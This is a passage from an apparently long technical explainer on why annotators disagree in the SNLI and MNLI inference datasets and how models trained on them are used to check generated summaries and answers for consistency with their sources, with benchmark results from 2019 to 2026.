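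They also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was 5.4 on unanimous pairs and 4.7 on pairs where the five labels split 3–2. LiveNLI's annotators could choose several labels if they felt uncertain, but in 83% of their responses they chose only one. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people who are fairly sure of their answers.

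## Why do annotators disagree?

Some disagreements in SNLI and MNLI come from labeling mistakes. Others arise because annotators read a sentence differently, or agree on what it means but differ on how sure they must be before calling a conclusion true. In a 2024 dataset built to separate mistakes from valid disagreement, removing the mistakes eliminated about a third of the disagreement.

### A mistake, a double reading and a question of certainty

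The premise of one MNLI pair is that newspaper preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four annotators label this pair and explain their labels. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose contradiction, reasoning that the price was 5 or 6 cents, not $5. One chose entailment, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." At least a month later, the four reviewed all the explanations, and the two who had chosen contradiction and entailment rejected their own explanations.

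A second MNLI pair has two readings. The premise is "Unfortunately, the magnet schools began the undoing of desegregation in Charlotte", and the hypothesis is "Desegregation was becoming disbanded in Charlotte thanks to the magnet schools." Of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, 81 chose entailment, since the schools are undoing desegregation in both sentences, and 13 chose contradiction. The writer of the premise regrets the undoing, while "thanks to" in the hypothesis can suggest approval. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) point out in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* that the sentences contradict each other if the reader focuses on that attitude.

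In a third pair, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods again. The hypothesis is "Sir James thinks it's absurd." Sixty-three annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. Two annotators can understand both sentences in the same way and still choose different labels, because a nod usually signals agreement but can also show that someone is listening. Disputes between entailment and neutral, like this one, are the ones that matter for a consistency check.

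### Ten sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe sorted 450 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs by the feature most likely to divide annotators. One of them developed the categories on 400 pairs and trained the other to use them. Both then categorised 110 further pairs, 60 of which had no gold label, and needed no new categories. Their agreement was 0.69 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

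The table gives the number of pairs in each category, with shortened examples. A pair can belong to more than one category.

| Class | Category | Premise / hypothesis | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | Probabilistic enrichment: the hypothesis is likely but not certain | Sir James nods. / Sir James agrees. | 165 |
| | Lexical: the answer depends on what a word covers | Technological advances come in waves. / Advances in electronics come in waves. | 124 |
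| | Implicature: one sentence hints at something without stating it | One village sells some of the most authentic papyrus. / No other place sells authentic papyrus. | 24 |
| | Imperfection: typos and fragments | "profit rather" / Our profit has not been good. | 22 |
| | Presupposition: the premise takes something for granted | What changed? / Nothing changed. | 12 |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Coreference: the sentences may be about different people, things or events | Her father was prime minister. / Her husband was prime minister. | 75 |
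| | Interrogative hypothesis: a question can't be true or false | Where is art? / What is the place of virtue? | 15 |
| | Temporal reference: the answer depends on the time | They cannot restrict a product's release after issuing it. / They cannot restrict its release. | 12 |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content: people overlook a small addition | 58% of the beds are empty. / 58% of the beds are empty, said the report. | 51 |
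| | High overlap: shared words make the sentences seem equivalent | From the townsfolk, it sounds convincing. / The townsfolk think it sounds convincing. | 8 |

Uncertain meaning accounts for 68% of these assignments, gaps in the guidelines for 20% and annotator behaviour for 12%. All the pairs are from MNLI and had close votes, so the mix may differ for SNLI's photo captions.

Annotators can still largely agree on pairs with a feature that could divide them. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on 13% of the probabilistic pairs and 25% of those with small additions. In the example about hospital beds, 97 people chose entailment even though the premise mentions no report. But only 32 accepted "current American history" where the premise had "current history", and only 7 accepted that windsurfing equipment was for hire "all year round" when the premise did not mention the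 season. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers overlook an addition more easily when it is further from the main point of the sentence. They also warn that a summary containing an invented "said the report" would be inaccurate. A checker trained on such labels could learn to accept invented details that seem incidental.

A percentage of votes also means different things in different categories. In the Sir James pair, 63% might reflect how likely each reader thinks Sir James is to agree. In the magnet-schools pair, 81% mostly reflects how many people settled on one reading, and each of them may have been certain. Jiang and de Marneffe proposed this distinction but did not test it. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the sentences, without asking the annotators.

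Logical words such as "no", "most" and "only" explain very little of the disagreement. Choi found that such words in the hypothesis accounted for 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy among ChaosNLI's pairs. Together, twenty measures of logical structure in the premise and hypothesis accounted for about 5%.

### How many labels are mistakes?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to give reasons for their labels and later to judge those reasons, in order to tell mistakes from valid minority opinions. Their dataset, VariErr, covers 500 randomly chosen MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

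In the first round, each of four annotators could give a pair more than one label, with a one-sentence explanation for each. This took about 26 hours per person and produced 1,933 explanations. The researchers set aside another 331 responses of "I don't know". In the second round, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements.

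A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still approves of their own explanation. The four annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 different labels, counting a label once per pair however many people chose it. By this definition, 129 of them were errors, or 14.7%. The rate varied a good deal by label:

| Label | Before review | After review | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 20% |
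| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 25% |

Pairs had an average of 1.76 different labels before the review and 1.50 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the labels beyond the first remained. Agreement rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call the remaining differences human label variation, meaning disagreement for valid reasons.

The error rate depends on who judges the explanations. If a label instead needs an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators approve, 236 of the 878 labels fail, or 27%. In the newspaper example, two of the other three accepted the explanation for contradiction that its own writer rejected. The 14.7% rate, which relies on annotators judging their own explanations, could be too low if people are reluctant to reject their own reasoning, or too high if reading the other explanations led them to abandon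 a defensible view. Neither figure is an error rate for MNLI as a whole, because all 500 pairs come from close votes.

### Can software find the mistakes?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if all the errors are at the top and about 14.7 if the order is random.

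| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| How a small model learned each label (best version) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of VariErr's four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Other annotators' approval of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, was nearly as good as the other annotators at choosing the top 100, but worse at ranking the whole list. Ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with the small model gave the best result, 50.4.

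Weber-Genzel and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that a few trained experts find errors better than 100 crowd workers. But VariErr's annotators had an advantage, because their own judgements define the errors. A label that all four chose counts as an error only if all four change their minds, so their votes would predict the errors fairly well even if they were no better at the task than the crowd.

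*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators in both rounds with language models. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored their own explanations. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, while VariErr's annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. The models also scored their explanations higher when they saw them one at a time than when they saw them alongside others.

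Discarding low-scoring explanations brought the models' label distributions closer to ChaosNLI's. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model matched the distribution of human labels better when they removed from its training data the errors the models had detected than when they removed the errors people had detected. This makes the method useful for predicting how people will label examples, but it doesn't show that the models recognise mistakes better than people do.

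### One label, several reasons

Annotators can agree on a label for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) divides their explanations into eight kinds. Six rely on the text, such as the meaning of a word or the premise's failure to mention something, and two rely on knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three explanations written for the same label, 613 (61%) had explanations of more than one kind. For one pair involving a sweatshirt and a tank top, one person argued that people don't usually wear the two together, and another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

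Annotators' reasons varied most for entailment, where 78% of pairs had more than one kind of explanation, compared with 48% for neutral and 57% for contradiction. People who agree that a sentence follows may therefore be relying on different evidence. For a consistency check, it matters whether that evidence comes from the source or from the reader's general knowledge.

Annotators also choose different labels for the same reason. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same categories to the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI. In one pair, the premise describes an author who starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that these hunches were unrealistic. Two LiveNLI annotators gave essentially the same reason for their labels, that the premise doesn't mention whether the hunches were realistic. One chose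 neutral and the other contradiction, a difference that doesn't matter for a consistency check.

### Personal leanings

Annotators also have habits that show up across many pairs. Hong and colleagues found that three of VariErr's four annotators chose neutral more than half the time, one in nearly 60% of cases, while the fourth chose it in 44%. All four worked on the same 500 pairs, so the difference can't come from the sentences. Among four LiveNLI annotators who shared 115 pairs, one chose neutral in 52% of cases and the other three leaned slightly towards entailment. Their reasoning also differed, with one basing 54% of their explanations on general knowledge of how people and things usually behave, and two others only 16% and 20%.

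Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to estimate how much such differences between annotators matter compared with differences between sentence pairs. When they counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, errors varied more between pairs than between annotators. When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied a great deal between annotators and hardly at all between pairs.

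Chew and colleagues also modelled how readily each judge in VariErr accepted explanations. They estimated that, on a typical pair, an average judge would accept about 91% of explanations, a fairly strict judge about 76% and a fairly lenient one about 97%. This evidence is not strong enough to support their conclusion that stable personal tendencies explain the disagreement better than the difficulty of the pairs does. Four judges are too few to measure how much annotators in general differ, and acceptance rates varied almost as much between pairs as between judges.

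The source of such leanings is unclear. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that characteristics such as age and gender do not consistently explain differences in NLI labels. They also cite a 2025 study of four language tasks in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement between two annotators may therefore be inconsistency that would also appear if one person labelled the same pair twice.

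### Would stricter guidelines help?

Researchers are divided over whether to reduce disagreement with more detailed instructions or to keep people's natural judgements. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, would fix gaps in the guidelines with clearer instructions but keep disagreement that comes from ambiguity in the text. Their proposed system first detects whether a pair is ambiguous, then writes out each reading and judges it separately. They acknowledge that researchers lack datasets that mark which pairs are ambiguous, and that no established method separates ambiguity from the other causes of disagreement.

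The proposal also depends on deciding which pairs are ambiguous, which is hard. Jayaweera and Dorr treat probabilistic enrichment, the largest category in Jiang and de Marneffe's taxonomy, as ambiguity in the text. But writing out the readings of the Sir James pair would not settle its label, because annotators disagree about how much a nod proves. Telling them to choose entailment only when no other explanation is plausible might settle it. The amount of disagreement that better guidelines could remove therefore depends largely on whether such pairs count as ambiguous.

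Kalouli, Real and colleagues tested the effect of guidelines directly in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*. They gave three teams of three graduate students the same 100 pairs from SNLI and SICK. One team used SNLI's guidelines. Another used revised guidelines, which told them to treat the premise as the caption of a picture and explained when two sentences are about the same thing. The third got only short definitions of the three labels. The researchers had chosen half of the pairs as clear-cut and half as controversial. In one controversial pair, the premise is that a woman is making a clay pot, and the hypothesis is that an artist is sculpting with clay.

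| Guidelines | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs | Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 | 2.14 |
| Revised | 76.7 | 52.5 | 1.95 |
| Definitions only | 50.8 | 38.9 | 1.50 |

The team without guidelines found the task easiest and agreed least. Kalouli and colleagues conclude that this undermines Christopher Manning's 2006 argument that people should annotate as naturally as possible. Agreement on the controversial pairs was almost the same with the revised guidelines as with SNLI's, so the table hardly supports their claim that the revised guidelines reduced controversy. The revised guidelines had a clear advantage (35.3 against 20.6) only when the researchers counted as controversial the pairs that each team had rated unusually difficult. Those were different pairs for each team, 14 for one and 20 for the other. Each team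 also had only three people, so one unusual annotator could change the result.

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) argue in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* that asking for a "strict" interpretation without defining "strict" still leaves annotators to decide which possibilities to take seriously. For example, a woman cutting a tomato is probably slicing it, but a strict reader could choose neutral because she might be cutting it into squares. In Kalouli and colleagues' experiment, however, agreement on clear-cut pairs was more than 20 points higher with either set of guidelines than with definitions alone, which suggests that even imperfect guidelines help.

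Nighojkar and colleagues think the larger problem is that "neutral" covers too much. They give two examples from UNLI, a 2020 dataset in which people used a slider to rate how likely SNLI hypotheses were. In both cases, four of SNLI's five annotators had chosen neutral. The hypothesis that a singer performing on stage is on *American Idol* scored 0.01 out of 1. The hypothesis that a boy playing in a paddling pool is cooling off in summer scored 0.89.

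One proposal splits the neutral label in two. A pair is a "true neutral" if there is no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction, and a "conflicting neutral" if there are strong reasons for both. An SNLI pair about two people embracing is a conflicting neutral, because the two face opposite directions in an ordinary hug but the same direction if one is hugging the other from behind. SNLI has no gold label for this pair.

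To test the idea, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five small language models, all from before 2025, to predict four labels instead of three. The models did worst when the fourth label was a general "disagreement" category, and better when the researchers split neutral pairs into high and low agreement. Splitting entailment or contradiction the same way also worked better than a disagreement category, so the result is not specific to neutral. Low agreement is also a poor sign of conflicting reasons, because a neutral pair can have low agreement when some people choose entailment and nobody chooses contradiction.

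Chew and colleagues suggest clarifying the sentences and instructions if most of the variation comes from the pairs. If most of it comes from the annotators, they suggest keeping the individual labels and collecting more information about the people who gave them. They place VariErr closer to the second case. But vague instructions may also explain an annotator's steady preference for neutral, if each annotator had to decide alone how certain "true" must be. Kalouli and colleagues gave each set of guidelines to different people, so their experiment can't show whether a clearer rule would remove one person's preference.

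## How is a model trained on these datasets used to check generated text?

A model trained on SNLI or MNLI estimates the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis. To check a generated text, researchers use the source as the premise and a generated sentence as the hypothesis, and accept the sentence if the probability is high enough. This worked badly in 2019 but much better by 2021, once researchers had stronger models and compared the texts sentence by sentence. The leading checkers in 2026 are much larger, and SNLI and MNLI play at most a small part in the training that researchers have described since 2022.

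### From three labels to one score

The classifier is a language model that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. It receives the premise and hypothesis together and returns three probabilities, one for each label, that add up to 1. Training on SNLI or MNLI adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the published label of most pairs.

For the summary of the news about Phyllis Schlafly's death that gave the wrong age, a good classifier might return probabilities of 0.03 for entailment, 0.07 for neutral and 0.90 for contradiction. For the one that added the year, it might return 0.10, 0.87 and 0.03 (all these figures are invented). The usual check keeps only the entailment probability, so both unsupported summaries get a low score.

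A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Raising it catches more unsupported sentences but also rejects more supported ones, so researchers set it using labelled examples that they keep separate from the test data. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) chose a separate threshold for each of six datasets of news summaries. They measured the verdicts by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries the checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects. In one dataset, 91% of the summaries are consistent, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 91% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

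Thresholds make checkers hard to compare, because a poor result may only mean that the threshold was badly chosen. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve shows, for every threshold, how many inconsistent texts a checker catches and how many consistent ones it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. If three consistent sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the consistent sentence scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

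A high AUC doesn't guarantee good verdicts, because someone still has to choose a threshold, and the best threshold for news summaries may not suit chatbot answers.

### An early setback

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke et al., 2019) tested models on 373 sentences from news articles, each paired with two machine-written summary sentences covering the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher entailment probability.

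| Model | Training data | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | MNLI | 58.7% |
| SSE | MNLI | 62.7% |
| BERT | MNLI | 64.1% |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 57.4% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 67.6% |
| Crowd workers | – | 83.9% |

With 373 pairs, each figure could be off by about five points, so the order of the better models is uncertain. All of them did better than guessing and much worse than people. Higher accuracy on MNLI also brought little improvement on this test. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's mismatched development set was ten points higher than SSE's, but BERT put only 1.4% more of the pairs in the right order.

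In one source sentence, the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife "has been opened for inspection just a day after his sudden passing". In the incorrect summary, the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave the incorrect summary an entailment probability of at least 0.96. BERT gave the correct summary 0.99, so it ranked the two correctly, but any threshold below 0.96 would have accepted both. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and that SNLI and MNLI differ too much from news text.

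They also used the models to choose among five machine-written summaries of each article. In 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect summaries, the summariser's own first choice was incorrect 42% of the time. BERT reduced this to 28% and ESIM only to 39%. The researchers then tried ESIM on 100 new articles, where the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This difference of three summaries could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that ESIM helped. They no longer had the BERT model for this test.

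### Training on artificial errors

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* introduced FactCC, a checker trained without NLI data. Its training examples were generated by rule from single sentences in news articles. To make inconsistent examples, the rules swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". For example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". To make consistent examples, they left the sentence unchanged or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. This produced about a million examples, roughly half inconsistent, without human labelling. The premise was the whole article, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of it.

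FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74.2% on 503 summary sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves. The same kind of model trained on MNLI reached 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The comparison put MNLI at a disadvantage, because the researchers had removed its neutral pairs so that both models would choose between two labels. The MNLI model's training data therefore had no hypotheses that were compatible with their premises but unsupported by them, as invented details often are.

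FactCC's advantage was also mostly confined to its own test. It ranked 70.0% of Falke and colleagues' pairs correctly, only slightly more than ESIM. On the six datasets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark, its average balanced accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 61.3% for an MNLI model that kept all three labels and also took the whole article as its premise. Summarisers make other errors besides swapping names and numbers. Most of the errors FactCC missed went against common sense, and its makers found such errors hard to generate with rules.

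### Comparing the texts sentence by sentence

Laban and colleagues blamed the poor results of NLI models on the length of the texts. SNLI and MNLI mostly pair single sentences, while an article may have fifty. Their method, SummaC, splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs an NLI model on every combination of a source sentence and a summary sentence.

Here is an invented example. The numbers are entailment probabilities.

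| Source sentence | "The Mill Lane library will close." | "Residents have collected 500 signatures." |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday evening. | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| It voted to shut the library on Mill Lane. | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Residents have started a petition. | 0.10 | 0.30 |

One source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, so SummaC takes the highest number in each column, 0.92 and 0.30. The summary's score is their average, 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary would pass, even though the source gives no number of signatures.

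Using the lowest column score instead of the average would give 0.30 and reject the summary. When Laban and colleagues tried this, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because a single mistake by the classifier is then enough to reject a good summary.

The highest number in a column can also be a mistake, and a longer article gives the classifier more chances to make one. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all the numbers in a column. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This version reached 74.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison, which generates questions and checks whether the summary and source give the same answers, reached 69.4% and was about 20 times slower.

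### Was length really the problem?

Long premises can't explain the poor results Falke and colleagues got in 2019, because they had already compared single sentences and had scored whole summaries with the same formula as SummaC's simpler version. Their models were weaker, and one of them, decomposable attention, reached only 56.9% when Laban and colleagues put it into SummaC.

Length does explain much of the trouble with a stronger model trained on MNLI, as the middle column shows. The model in the last column was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. All figures are balanced accuracy for the simpler version of SummaC.

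| Premise / hypothesis | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source / whole summary | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Whole source / one sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| One sentence / one sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Two sentences / one sentence | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Splitting the texts raised the MNLI model's score by 14 points but did not raise the other model's score. Training on VitaminC examples may have helped the other model handle longer texts, but the models also differ in design, so the training data may not be the only cause.

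The choice between SNLI and MNLI also affected the scores. With the same base model, the simpler version scored 66.6% after training on SNLI and 70.9% after training on MNLI, while the version with learned weights scored 62.4% and 73.0%. Laban and colleagues attribute this to SNLI's photo captions, which are less like news than MNLI's ten genres.

Splitting the source creates a new problem when a summary sentence depends on two source sentences. Suppose an article says "Ana Ruiz joined the firm in 2010. She became its chief executive on Monday." A summary might say that Ana Ruiz, who joined in 2010, is the firm's new chief executive. The two sentences together support this, but neither does alone, and the second doesn't give her name. Both entailment probabilities should be low, so SummaC would reject a correct summary.

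Using two source sentences at a time would fix this example, but it raised the scores in the table by less than a point. The pairs didn't overlap, so support spread across an article's second and third sentences was still split between two pairs. The benchmark's news summaries may also rarely combine sentences in this way.

### How well did these methods work beyond news summaries?

*TRUE* tested the methods on a wider range of text in 2022. Five of its 11 datasets contain summaries, three contain chatbot replies based on a given text, two contain claims for fact-checking and one contains paraphrases. The table gives average AUC and excludes the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's classifier had been trained on them.

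| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters, whole source as premise | 81.5 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 81.4 |
| Q², which generates questions and compares the answers | 80.7 |
| FactCC | 66.7 |
| Average of the first three methods' scores | 86.0 |

The NLI model in the first row was trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) rather than SNLI or MNLI. ANLI is a later dataset for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool existing models. Q² also uses an NLI model to judge whether two answers match. A smaller version of the first model scored 76.8, so size mattered too.

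Even with thresholds tuned on the same examples, the three best methods got only about 75% of their verdicts right. All three, including SummaC, did worse when the source was longer than 200 words, and all missed some subtle errors. For example, one source says that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the generated text says that it is "actually a french word". The researchers checked 80 of the apparent errors that all three methods had made and found that 35 were mistakes in the human labels.

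### Mixing NLI data with other data

After 2022, researchers looked for better training data. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, was trained on more than 30 datasets, converted into pairs of a context and a claim. These included SNLI and datasets for question answering, fact-checking, paraphrasing and summarisation. AlignScore compares each generated sentence with passages of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), takes the best score for each sentence and averages the results (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). A passage of that length usually includes neighbouring sentences, so a generated sentence that draws on two of them is less of a problem.

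AlignScore averaged an AUC of 86.2 on TRUE's 11 datasets, compared with 82.5 for SummaC. But it could misjudge small changes to a claim. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a correct claim, its score dropped from 0.98 to 0.02. When they misspelt Archduchess Marie Louise's name as "Mari Louze", the score stayed at 0.97.

AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples. Wang and colleagues got better results with about a tenth as many, after removing poor examples and adding some with altered names and numbers. Their base model scored 83.6 overall when trained on this cleaned mixture alone, and 86.0 when trained first on MNLI and similar NLI datasets. With another base model, training on the NLI datasets first made no difference (84.1 without it and 83.8 with it).

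Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, replaced FactCC's artificial errors with errors made by summarisers. They trained summarisers of five sizes, had them summarise news articles, and used a large language model, FLAN-PaLM, to label the 1.4 million summaries as consistent or not. About a third were inconsistent. They then trained a smaller model on these labels and ANLI. Its average AUC on TRUE's five summarisation datasets was 87.8, compared with 82.7 for a model trained on ANLI alone and 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM.

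To compare the two kinds of errors fairly, Gekhman and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 examples of each.

| Training data | Same news source as the training articles | Different news source |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC's artificial errors | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Summarisers' own errors | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Training on the artificial errors worked about as well as training on ANLI for familiar articles and much worse for unfamiliar ones, which fits FactCC's weak results outside its own test. Adding ANLI to the training data from summarisers' errors raised the average AUC over both kinds of article only from 85.2 to 86.4. NLI data also contributed indirectly, because FLAN-PaLM had been trained on NLI tasks before it labelled the summaries.

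MiniCheck, from 2024, is a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that it correctly judged 83.1% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. A small checker is useful because a long answer contains many sentences to check. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimates that running the LLM-AggreFact tests cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

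### Which checkers lead in 2026?

The MiniCheck team also created LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. The claims include summary sentences, answers from search engines and claims from Wikipedia, each with a source text and a human label for whether the source supports it. A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets. Checkers on the leaderboard may not use a separate threshold for each dataset.

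Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leading systems as of 15 November 2026:

| Model | Company | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 |

These "decision models" answer a question with probabilities instead of text. They work much like an NLI classifier, but the user can choose the question. The first three have 27 billion parameters each. Hobbs and Hinson sell a rival system, GauntletScore, which combines the answers of two decision models and a general language model. By their own measurement, it also scores 79.5.

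The differences between these systems are too small to establish a winner. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the scores of all five models. One of the 11 datasets has only 57 unsupported claims, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 0.08 points, more than GauntletScore's unrounded lead of 0.06 points over nimble-v4-max.

General language models perform about as well as the specialised checkers. Hobbs and Hinson compared the three unnamed models inside GauntletScore on a sample of 2,992 claims. All three counted a claim as supported if its probability was at least 0.5.

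| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |

The decision models missed about a third of the unsupported claims, while the general model missed a fifth but rejected twice as many supported ones. A higher threshold would make the decision models stricter, so the 0.5 threshold may explain part of this difference. The paper doesn't report AUC for the three models, which would measure how well they rank claims regardless of threshold.

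Small checkers also remain competitive with some larger models. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on five of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, worse on five and equally well on one. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports an average of 83.7 for its own checker and 81.4 for MiniCheck on six of these datasets. These averages are not comparable with the leaderboard's, which cover all 11. On one of the five omitted datasets, the leading systems score between 64 and 68, which is among their lowest results.

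### Do SNLI and MNLI still serve as training data?

Some small, ready-made classifiers are trained on SNLI and MNLI, such as the one used in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. Such a model takes little compute to run and needs no new labels.

Hobbs and Hinson do not say what data the five leading checkers were trained on, so it could include SNLI and MNLI. Methods published since 2022 mostly rely on ANLI or on examples that language models have written or labelled. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model to reason briefly before it gives a verdict, using a version of LLM-AggreFact with the reasoning added. The question in its prompt is still whether the claim is "entailed by the document", and the model can answer only yes or no.

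## Does "entailment" in SNLI and MNLI mean "supported by the source"?

"Entailment" in SNLI and MNLI does not always mean "supported by the source". The annotators could use their general knowledge, while many consistency checks accept only the source as evidence. The annotators also assumed that both sentences described the same scene, which is unsafe when a search engine has picked the source. A model can get about two-thirds of SNLI's labels right without seeing the premise, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that it can check one text against another.

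### How much may a reader add to the source?

Bowman and colleagues asked SNLI's workers to write captions "using only the caption and what you know about the world", and Williams and colleagues used almost the same words for MNLI. Neither prompt limited how much knowledge workers could use. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) notes that the field has little guidance on where to set that limit, and cites Manning's standard of a typical, informed and attentive reader. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests, treats "The reaction was strongly exothermic" as entailing "The reaction media got very hot", an inference that requires some knowledge of chemistry.

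Consistency checks have no single rule for what counts as supported either. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks medical claims against quotations from guidelines, and its prompt forbids the automatic judge from using any outside knowledge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires a summary sentence to be "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source, and the judge must reject it when in doubt. *FaithLens* (2025) is looser and accepts a statement that the document strongly implies. *WinSyn* (2026) is the loosest of the four and counts common knowledge as supported even if the retrieved passages don't contain it.

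The standards can lead to different labels for a summary of a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The story reports that in 1963 Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected a sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters six times. Readers following SNLI's instructions would choose entailment if they knew that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, and neutral if they didn't. Readers applying the strict rule would choose neutral either way.

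The example comes from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, who gave such sentences a category of their own, "Out-Dependent". If D is the document and E is knowledge of the world, a sentence s belongs there when

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s.

A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge, which doesn't include knowing what words mean. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries, and about 9% were Out-Dependent on average across the summarisers. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, one of the best summarisers they tested, were unfaithful to the source. The choice of standard can therefore affect as many sentences as outright errors do.

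The definition covers two different uses of knowledge. The green jacket needs outside knowledge to connect the source to the claim. The year of Phyllis Schlafly's death, which a summary added, comes entirely from outside the source. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these uses in its annotation guidelines. Annotators may use common knowledge, or even a web search, to interpret the premise, but the claim that the sky is blue remains neutral if the premise is about something else. Under this rule, the summary about Nicklaus would pass, but the added year would not.

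### Merging neutral and contradiction

A consistency check usually needs only two answers, supported or not supported. Merging neutral and contradiction removes some disagreements and leaves others as they were:

| Five labels | Gold label | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| C C N C C | contradiction | 5–0, not supported |
| N C N C N | neutral | 5–0, not supported |
| N N E C N | neutral | 4–1, not supported |
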